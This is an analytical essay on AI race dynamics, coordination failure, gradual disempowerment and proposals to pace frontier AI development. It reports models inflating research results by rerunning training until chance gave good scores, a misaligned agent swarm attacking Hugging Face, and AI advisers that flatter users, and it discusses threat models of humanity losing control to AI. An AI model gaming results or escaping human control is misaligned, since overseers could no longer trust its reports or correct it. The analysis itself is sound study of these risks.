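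Barnett replied that the curse does harm only if the project is bad, and that there is a reverse curse when too many people have a veto. For example, if any of five regulators can block a good project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly wanting to, the chance that at least one does is also 41 percent. However, regulators can approve a wrongly blocked project the next year, though people it would have saved will die in the meantime. If a project wrongly goes ahead and causes extinction, nobody can correct the mistake.

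Suppose instead that the five developers agree to follow a majority vote. The chance that they build a bad project falls from 41 percent to less than 1 percent, and the chance that they block a good one is equally low. So even if the race came entirely from honest disagreement, the developers would need to coordinate to deal with it. This is difficult because the most optimistic developer, which is also the most convinced that the others are wrong, has to accept being outvoted.

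### When beliefs follow incentives

After Barnett's criticism, Sharpe withdrew the claim that everyone might privately agree that the race is mad. He suggested that the race gives people powerful reasons not to think too hard about its dangers. Motivated reasoning is more likely when the rewards are large and the risks are spread out, uncertain and perhaps far away. Barnett saw no reason to expect more motivated reasoning from one side than the other, since people who campaign for a pause also have motives to dismiss AI's benefits.

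Both sides can fool themselves, but a developer who decides AI is too dangerous may have to give up a career and a fortune. A developer's mistake is also more dangerous than a campaigner's, because the developer can act on it without persuading anyone else. Selection could produce similar optimism without self-deception. People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build seldom start companies to build it, so the estimates that guide the industry tend to come from the optimistic end of the range.

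Developers' financial interests don't determine everything they believe. Huamani and Chan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching potentially record-breaking stock market offerings when their leaders called for a slowdown, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026. Leaders who believed only what was good for business would probably have played down the danger then, unless they thought the warnings would help sell shares.

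A developer's opinion of its rivals may be harder to correct. A developer can admit that AI is extremely dangerous and keep building, as long as it believes its own AI is safer than the alternatives. Five developers could each sincerely believe they are the most careful, but at least four of them would be wrong.

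## The case that coordination failure would outlast alignment

Even if every developer had a reliable alignment method and used it, so that each AI system did what its owner wanted, the owners would still be rivals. In *Alignment is not all you need*, Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, lists three problems that would remain. Competition might push even careful developers to deploy too soon. Whoever controlled the first very capable systems might dominate everyone else. And once AI produced all the wealth, people would have no leverage over the AI's owners.

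A reader replied that a company with a working alignment method would have every reason to use it, since skipping it would be fatal. Adam Jones answered that this is true only of methods that make an AI serve its creators. An AI could serve them perfectly and still be bad for the rest of the world.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch went further in March 2021, with a set of stories in which competition kills everyone, including the owners. In the first story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, technology companies sell software that helps managers run a business. The software turns out good enough to manage staff directly, so companies use it to replace managers and even some chief executives. Companies that keep human managers are slower and lose business, which forces them to automate too.

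The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, start trading mainly with one another and with robotic factories that can make almost anything. One of these companies develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

At first, people do well because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the companies switch to digital currencies because ordinary banks are too slow, and regulators lose the payment records they need for audits. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Lawsuits fail because they have to show harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies threaten human survival, people depend on them for basic needs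 and can't get past their defences. The companies keep expanding until they have used up the farmland, the drinking water or the oxygen.

Critch then describes a version in which companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. Governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

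The ending is the same because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Likewise, shutting down or aligning one company might achieve little, so he recommends reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

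A reviewer of the post objected that real economies aren't this efficient. Large companies can waste money for years, and customers may resist automation. This would slow the process, which matters because the scenario depends on governments falling behind.

### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in the comments under Critch's post, that these AI systems don't seem to be aligned, since the shareholders end up with nothing. He asked why an automated chief executive that really worked for them wouldn't explain the danger to the board and ask for help. He also asked why aligned systems wouldn't work as hard to secure oxygen, if it was running out, as they do to supply the factories with electricity.

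Critch answered by describing how a board might give up control. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law discourages deals between competitors.

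Christiano counts it as a standard example of misalignment when an AI keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they really want. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned". He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But small errors build up this way only if nobody corrects them, and a mostly aligned system should help its owners correct them.

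Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Critch agreed with another reader that the production web story would stop being plausible if either alignment or coordination were much better. The story therefore depends on both partly failing, and it doesn't show that competition would be fatal if alignment were complete.

Their factual disagreement is about how much people would have to give up to keep AI serving them. Christiano thinks they would give up very little once alignment works. A company can invest as aggressively as its rivals and still let its shareholders decide how to use the proceeds. Christiano estimates that someone who saves 95 percent when the average is 99 percent, in order to spend more on human purposes, would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is only about 31 percent.)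 That person would still be thousands of times richer than at the start.

Critch thinks more would be lost because groups that care only about production can spread. If a business culture of this kind made one country stronger, a rival country could copy it to keep up. Critch expects the production-minded companies in the two countries to cooperate better than the countries themselves, because simple goals are easier to agree on than complicated human ones. Christiano asked why they would, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them. Critch replied that highly automated companies would be better at finding deals that benefit both sides. However, companies whose AI worked for people could use the same bargaining skills, so Christiano has the stronger argument.

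Christiano expects reasonably aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people do today. He thinks they could also help their owners negotiate the treaties needed to avoid a disaster. He therefore favours work on alignment and on existing human institutions over technical research into cooperation between AI systems. Critch thinks that such research could help people and institutions cooperate too. He also expects companies to neglect it, whereas they already have a commercial reason to fund alignment.

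At the time, Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance of extinction this century from cultures racing to give up control of their technology, and about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power. Another participant thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, because AI advisers would warn the American and Chinese governments that they were about to die. The participant expected those governments to be able to make and enforce a deal, since they are powerful and there are few of them.

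### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Employers pay wages because they need workers. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and those people can refuse. If AI does all of this better, these institutions can prosper while neglecting people.

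Culture is the least obvious case. Tom Davidson praises this part of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though he is otherwise critical of it. A society whose beliefs made its members unproductive, or got them killed, used to lose out to others. Once AI does the work, a society could adopt such beliefs and still grow richer.

Adam Jones compares the political problem to the "resource curse". Countries that get most of their wealth from natural resources tend to have bad institutions and high inequality. If AI puts every country in this position, governments could replace wages with a universal basic income, but he asks what incentive they would have to keep paying it to people who offer nothing in return. The United States also seems unlikely to share its AI wealth with Russia and China.

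These failures reinforce one another because people usually use one institution to correct another. If employers mistreat workers, voters can elect a government that regulates them. If the government refuses, workers can strike. Suppose taxes on wages provide 80 percent of a government's revenue. If a general strike halves those taxes, the government loses 40 percent of its revenue. If AI has reduced the share from wages to 5 percent, the same strike costs the government only 2.5 percent. The companies that now pay most of the taxes also have more influence over the government. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, the companies can use these to persuade people that nothing is wrong.

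In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse. In his view, people would notice what was happening to them, argue about it and organise against it. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. He borrows the historian Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

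Davidson also expects a slow process to give people time to understand the problem and respond. Davidson is right that resistance is likely, but resistance works best while governments still need people's labour and consent. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, people who wait for clear evidence will have less power to act on it.

### Everyone, or nearly everyone?

People could keep some economic power after losing their wages, because they would still own the companies. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, governments can tax those wages. Aligned AI can also invest on its owners' behalf, and rich owners would still influence culture through what they buy.

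Most people own little capital, so they could lose nearly all their influence. But Davidson finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose theirs. Such leaders number perhaps a few dozen, deal with one another repeatedly, and could ask truthful superintelligent advisers where events were heading. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

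Permanent rule by a few people could still be an existential catastrophe, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that control of an aligned AGI could give them far more power than any technology does today. But such rule isn't a coordination problem among the rulers, because they gain from it, and better cooperation among them could make it more secure. The production web, by contrast, is a coordination problem in the full sense, since its owners die along with everyone else and all of them would gain from a deal.

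### Can owners step back, and would AI warn them?

An obedient AI can't protect people from an owner who doesn't care about them, so solving alignment isn't enough if institutions fail. An argument that the owners would be ruined too must also assume that no owner can step back from the competition without losing, and that AI advisers either don't warn their owners or can't help them.

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of the argument gave a simple model to support the first premise. Two teams of people and AI systems compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but requires that its people stay in charge. The defender expects Team A to win, but its people to lose control.

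A critic replied that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for B and let B's people decide how to use what it wins in the long run. If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on it. Suppose this takes a month and has a 50 percent chance of success, and that B's lead is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three. B's chance of winning with its people in charge falls from one in two to one in six. This is a serious loss, but it happens only once, and it is caused by unsolved alignment.

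A recurring loss would be much worse for B. If keeping people in charge reduced B's power relative to A's by 1 percent every week, B would have 59 percent as much power as A after a year and 35 percent after two. The defender expects the loss to recur because checking whether a system is aligned may still take a lot of resources even when most systems are aligned.

Providing for people is probably not the main burden. The critic estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 percent of world GDP. Another participant answered that maintaining today's living standards would cost closer to 100 percent of current world GDP, but even that would be only 1 percent of an economy 100 times as large.

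War is a more plausible setting for the first premise, because a country that stops to consult its leaders could lose before they decide. In another of Critch's stories, two countries set up systems to retaliate automatically against an attack, and a malfunction in one starts a war that kills everyone. Good advisers would warn against these systems, but each country might still fear being the only one without them.

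A warning may be useless to someone who can't act on it alone. Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* compare the situation to climate change, where decades of scientific warnings haven't produced enough action. Optimists compare it to nuclear war, which leaders have a strong selfish reason to avoid. The nuclear comparison fits better if a few governments control the most powerful AI and can see that they are about to lose everything, but climate change is the closer match if the losses are gradual and many companies and countries have to agree.

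People might also rely on AI advisers that serve them badly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how an AI that only gives advice can erode a person's power when its influence changes with the person's reliance on it. The modeled adviser pursues a goal other than the person's power, so this is a danger from imperfect alignment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, treats deferring to an AI as harmful when it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to judgments that aren't really their own, but stresses that deference isn't harmful in itself.

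Trying to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other companies that adapt their models for customers. In this scenario, many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Truthful systems are available, but most people dismiss their warnings as biased. People who take the warnings seriously are less willing to deploy AI, so they lose influence.

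Davidson doubts that such half-aligned AI would last, because millions of AI systems could be working on better alignment in the meantime. But he also allows that people might solve the technical problem and then choose not to make AI truthful. More alignment research wouldn't help in that case, because developers would already know how to build an honest adviser but too few people would want one.

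## Whether more time would lower the risk

Paul Christiano argues in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, that how much people need to cooperate depends on how much they give up by choosing a safe system. If safe AI is as cheap and effective as any other kind, people have little reason to use unsafe AI, even if society coordinates badly. If safe AI is worse, they have to agree to do without the better product. Technical progress and coordination can therefore each make up for a lack of the other.

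### How large an alignment tax can society afford?

Christiano compares the cost of a safe system with that of the cheapest system that can do the same work, and the difference is called the alignment tax. He thinks society has a good chance of coping if safe systems are 90 percent as efficient as unsafe ones, but probably couldn't if they were only 10 percent as efficient.

Compounding explains much of the difference. Suppose safe investments grow by 5 percent a year, and people who use unsafe AI start with 1 percent of the world's wealth. If unsafe AI makes their investments grow by 5.5 percent a year, their share is still about 1 percent after a decade. If it makes them grow by 50 percent a year, their share rises to 26 percent after ten years and 93 percent after twenty, and they may not control what their AI does with that wealth. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity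 would multiply a group's relative influence by between 30 and 1,000 every decade.

Mild pressure can offset a small advantage for unsafe AI. Engineers may prefer projects they think are good for people, which makes unsafe projects a little harder to staff, and a few leading countries could add some regulation. Offsetting a tenfold advantage would require strict controls that almost everybody obeyed, and Christiano would be surprised if international politics produced them.

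He therefore advises alignment researchers to aim for highly efficient safe systems. Raising their efficiency from 10 to 90 percent would help more than raising it from 1 to 10 percent, because society would probably still fail at 10. Going from 90 to 100 percent matters less. His advice changes if AI progresses so fast that the first developer can overtake the world within weeks. A safe system a tenth as efficient might then take ten weeks to do this instead of one, which would be good enough unless a rival was less than about nine weeks behind.

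### A deadline and an unsolved problem

If nobody has found a safe design yet, part of the tax is the wait for one. Suppose that AI will become dangerous in exactly one year, and that researchers have the same chance of solving alignment in every month they work on it. If the average time to a solution is m years, the chance of having one within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m).

The table shows what happens if an agreement adds two years to the deadline. The last column gives the total time researchers would need for a 90 percent chance of success.

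| Average time to solve alignment | Solved within 1 year | Solved within 3 years | Time needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | Nearly 100% | 7 months |
| 3 years | 28% | 63% | 7 years |
| 30 years | 3% | 10% | 69 years |

Two extra years raise the chance of success by 35 percentage points if alignment takes three years on average, but by less than 10 if it takes three months or thirty years. If it takes three months, researchers will probably finish without the delay, and if it takes thirty years, they probably won't finish even with it. The gain is largest when the average is about 1.8 years, where the delay raises the chance of success from 42 to 81 percent.

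Coordination that delays AI development for a fixed period is most valuable if alignment is moderately difficult. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky instead call for a halt until researchers solve alignment, which might take decades.

In this model, the chance of success depends only on t divided by m, so tripling the time available has the same effect as tripling the speed of research. In the middle case, either would raise the chance of success from 28 to 63 percent. Someone deciding how to spend money or political effort can ask which of the two is easier to achieve.

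The formula assumes a breakthrough is as likely on the first day as after ten years of work. But researchers may have to complete several steps in order. Suppose the three-year problem has four such steps, each taking nine months on average. The chance of finishing is then 5 percent within one year and 57 percent within three, so the delay helps even more than before. If the thirty-year problem also has four steps, the chance of finishing within three years is less than one in a thousand, and the delay is practically useless. One of the crucial questions in the LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* is whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that more researchers working in parallel couldn't speed up.

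The model also assumes that people recognise a solution when they have one. More time gives researchers more chances to find a real solution, but also more chances to accept a false one. If false solutions turn up as often as real ones, and developers adopt whichever comes first, the chance of success cannot exceed 50 percent, however long they wait.

The model also leaves out partial solutions, although a method that halved the risk would be well worth having. And it treats the speed of alignment research as constant, when the research may go much faster once there are better systems to study.

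### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

Dario Amodei's case for slowing down depends on that last point. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the pause made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

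He calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability. He gives two reasons for urgency. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

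An early pause would have delayed the models that researchers can learn from along with the dangerous ones. If a year of alignment research on the 2023 models achieved as much as a month on today's, a year's pause in 2023 would have added about a month's progress at today's pace. But time is useful for more than alignment research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, notes that countries took decades to build the trust and inspection systems behind earlier arms control treaties. Countries could have started building these for AI in 2023, without powerful models to study.

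If better models are more informative, Amodei's argument also seems to favour waiting until the last safe moment before slowing down. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) attributes a plan like this to Anthropic, in which the company would race to build the most capable AI it thought it could control, then use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then. In the three-year example, an extra month raises the chance of success from 28 to 30 percent.

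It is also hard to know when the last safe moment is. Olle Häggström, who opposes acceleration, compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) describes Amodei's first proposal as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. Slowing down helps a driver who can see far enough ahead to brake in time, but developers may get no such warning.

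### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

Recursive self-improvement could shorten the time available, because each generation of AI would help build the next sooner. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute explains that capabilities could then advance faster than people can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards. It adds that there are also reasons why progress could slow down.

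Anthropic reported in June that the length of the tasks AI models could finish about half the time was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Length here means the time a person would need. Claude could manage four-minute software tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic acknowledges that this overstates the gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

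Claude has improved dramatically at tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) incorrectly says that Claude itself ran 52 times faster.

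Claude's judgment about what to try next is improving more slowly. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice, and asked models what they would have done instead. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases, and those of Mythos Preview in 64 percent. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had already made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 percent.

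Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the model hadn't seen. Sol's method, which seemed to come from earlier work, produced 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

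Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, even though their reasoning identified this as misleading. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, apparently recalled the human method from their training data but couldn't fully match it either. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but that progress has been "exceptionally fast".

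Other evidence is also mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below the company's High threshold for self-improvement, yet The Decoder reported that Sol had carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl's complaint that the big AI companies were boarding a "hype train". But progress could speed up a great deal without full automation. If people only have to choose what to work on and AI does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work.

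### Will alignment research speed up too?

If AI makes all research faster, it should speed up alignment research too. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, teams of Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

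In the toy model, speeding up all research equally does not change the chance of success. If both the deadline and the average time to solve alignment shrink to a quarter, the ratio between them stays the same. The danger comes from speeding up capabilities more than alignment. If AI makes capabilities research four times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast, the deadline in the middle case moves from one year to three months, while the average time to solve alignment falls from three years to 18 months. The chance of solving it in time drops from 28 to 15 percent. But a two-year delay would now raise it to 78 percent, because alignment researchers would have their faster tools throughout the delay.

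Capabilities research is probably easier to speed up than alignment research. Claude improves quickly at making code run faster because it can time the code to see whether it succeeded. Nobody has a similar test for whether a superintelligence would remain safe after gaining the power to take over, so people have to check alignment research more slowly. The misleading reports that Owen and Bye describe are also a bigger problem in alignment research. People can catch an exaggerated claim about a training method by measuring the result, but they might not catch one about safety until it was too late to correct.

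Human review can limit how much AI speeds up alignment work. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If people have to do a quarter of the work on an alignment project, AI can make the project at most four times as fast, even if it does the rest instantly. A developer that skipped human review would avoid this limit, but its AI might then pass its faults on to later models. Anthropic worries that misalignment that is rare today could become more common and harder to understand with each generation.

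### How much time could pacing buy?

Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much such measures would delay AI that can fully automate AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers both waiting periods and a six-week delay to one pretraining run, the first main stage of training a model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) covers a stronger measure, limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027.

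The last column of the table applies each delay to the toy model, with a one-year deadline and an average of three years to solve alignment.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance of solving alignment in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.3% |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 28.5% |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | 2 weeks | 29.3% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months | 32.2% |
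| 15% limit on computing for capabilities | 1 year | 48.7% |

The estimated delays are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining run is slightly too low. Still, most of the estimates are far below the year or two in Amodei's argument. Developers that delay one training run lose very little time because they can keep experimenting, whereas a limit on computing power slows the experiments too.

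Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping on safety research. He and Amodei disagree largely about the size of m. Amodei's extra time would change the odds enormously if m is about two years, but would leave most of the danger in place if m is thirty.

### A jump when development resumes

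A common objection to a pause is that chips would pile up while training was halted. If the world's supply of AI chips tripled every year, a two-year halt would leave developers with nine times as much computing power when they started again. They might then make two years of progress in a few months, so the pause would have gained less time than it seemed to. The jump would also be dangerous because developers would have fewer intermediate models to test their safety methods on.

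Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which he compares to flattening a curve. Society would let AI advance faster when comfortable with the risks and slow it down when institutions were falling behind.

Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would use more of their chips to serve customers and do safety research, but they could switch those chips back to capabilities research. If regulators raised the limit from 15 to 60 percent overnight, capabilities researchers would have four times as much computing power, so regulators would have to raise it gradually. People would also keep thinking of new methods to try once they had the chips.

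Even so, a jump cancels the whole benefit only if it uses up all the time gained. In the middle case, a two-year delay followed by a jump that used up one of those years would still raise the chance of success from 28 to 49 percent. Regulators can limit the lost time by planning, before they slow development, how it will speed up again.

### Less careful rivals

A slowdown might also let the least cautious developers catch up, which Anthropic warns could leave everyone less safe. Suppose a careful developer delays for two years in the middle case, creating a probability q that a careless rival gets there first and causes a disaster. The chance of a good outcome is then 63 percent multiplied by 1 − q, which is higher than 28 percent as long as q is below about 55 percent. If alignment takes only three months on average, q has to be below 2 percent, so a careful developer has less reason to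 risk losing its lead when the problem is easier.

People usually think of China as the United States' main rival in AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead of a few months in research matters less than the American advantage in computing power, which is about nine to one. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American company would therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. It could then put a good deal of its computing power into safety and still keep up, but only as long as China can't get enough advanced chips to close the gap.

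Companies might not even lose much progress by slowing down. Parrack points out that OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Companies could use the time to protect their models from theft, which could quickly erase a lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, and may steal the models or the methods behind them. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

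These replies justify a short delay without China's agreement, but not a very long one. A nine-to-one advantage could shrink over ten years, and Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for the slowdown he considers necessary. So people who expect alignment to take a year or two can hope that cooperation inside one country will be enough, while those who expect it to take decades need an agreement between rivals.

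### Wasting the extra time

Companies could also use a delay to develop new products, or to do research that makes models more useful but no safer. A two-year delay won't make alignment more likely to be solved if nobody works on it in that time. Amodei accepts that developers have to use the time wisely, but competition rewards them for using it in other ways.

A limit on computing power for capabilities makes some kinds of waste less likely. In an example from Larsen and Dean, the share of a company's computing power that goes to research unrelated to capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. Alignment research also needs good researchers and ideas, so it wouldn't become almost three times as fast. Larsen and Dean think the year their plan would gain is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it to set up a stronger and more lasting system of control. If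 governments succeeded, a one-year delay could lead to a much longer one, even without progress on alignment.

The rule for ending a slowdown also affects how developers use the time. If it ends on a fixed date, they can just wait. If it ends only when they can show that the next model is safe, they have a strong reason to work on safety, but also a reason to settle for unconvincing evidence. Someone else would have to judge that evidence, and if alignment takes thirty years, the judge would have to keep refusing some of the world's richest companies for decades.

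## Whether companies hold back under competition

The race models predict that a developer with a close rival will give up safety for speed. That prediction can be compared with what developers had done by December 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause, OpenAI had twice stopped some of its training, and the leading American developers had spent nearly three months talking publicly about slowing down together.

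### What experts expected of competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that in late 2025, 272 experts rated competition among AI developers and states at 3.49 on a five-point scale of expected severity. This tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating among 24 risks. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so most of the outcomes they considered may fall far short of extinction.

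The experts were more hopeful about precautions. They estimated that even with practical safety measures in place, five risks would still have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, including dangerous capabilities but not competition. So they thought such measures could cut the danger from competition by about two-fifths or more.

That doesn't show that competition is the easier problem to fix, because the experts were asked to assume that companies and governments had adopted the measures, and competition gives them a reason not to. The two risks also overlap, since competition causes much of its harm by leading someone to release a dangerous system too early.

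### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, bases the required safeguards on what the company's models can do. It used to include a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that promise, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical newsletter article. Anthropic replaced the promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals the company publishes and grades itself against.

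Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He presented the move away from them as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that one company's pause doesn't make the world safer while the rest of the industry continues at speed.

Kaplan is right if rivals will continue regardless of what Anthropic does. In the earlier example of two players deciding whether to deploy an unsafe AGI, going first was the better choice only if the rival was more than 60 percent likely to deploy anyway. But a promise can change what rivals do. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower pace leads the others to slow down too. A promise to pause would matter most when competition gets tough, and one that lapses then won't convince anyone.

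A voluntary policy can be useful even if it doesn't fully bind the company, because lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do. The revision weakens this benefit as well, since a law modelled on the new policy might require only a published roadmap, whereas one modelled on the old policy could have stopped a release.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in June, when it called for a way to pause globally. According to Quartz, the company thought a pause by one developer would change who was in the lead without creating the wider deliberation that was needed. Several well-funded developers in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Without such checks, Anthropic warned, "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

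### Amodei's race to the top

Competition might also encourage safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and others copy it to attract staff, customers and good publicity. His main evidence comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

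This is one chief executive's account of his rivals' motives, and he refers to the practice only as "X", so it is hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that didn't affect their decision, which could lead other companies to overestimate its importance.

Even if Amodei is right about hiring, the effect should be much stronger for some practices than for others. Suppose a safety practice costs $50 million a year and attracts 20 researchers, each worth $5 million a year more to the company than the person it would otherwise have hired. The company gets $100 million a year in value for its $50 million, so it should adopt the practice, and its rivals have to match it or keep losing people. But a delay that cost the company $20 billion in sales would have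 to attract 4,000 such researchers to pay for itself. The race to the top can therefore spread cheap, visible practices without slowing anyone down much.

Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence on others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy.

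Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which pushes its rivals into both races. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place. In most versions of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, adding a competitor raises the risk of disaster. To reduce the risk overall, Anthropic's example would have to improve its rivals' behaviour enough to offset the extra competition, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved without that example.

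### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has made larger sacrifices to hold back. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its scores on tasks. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September.

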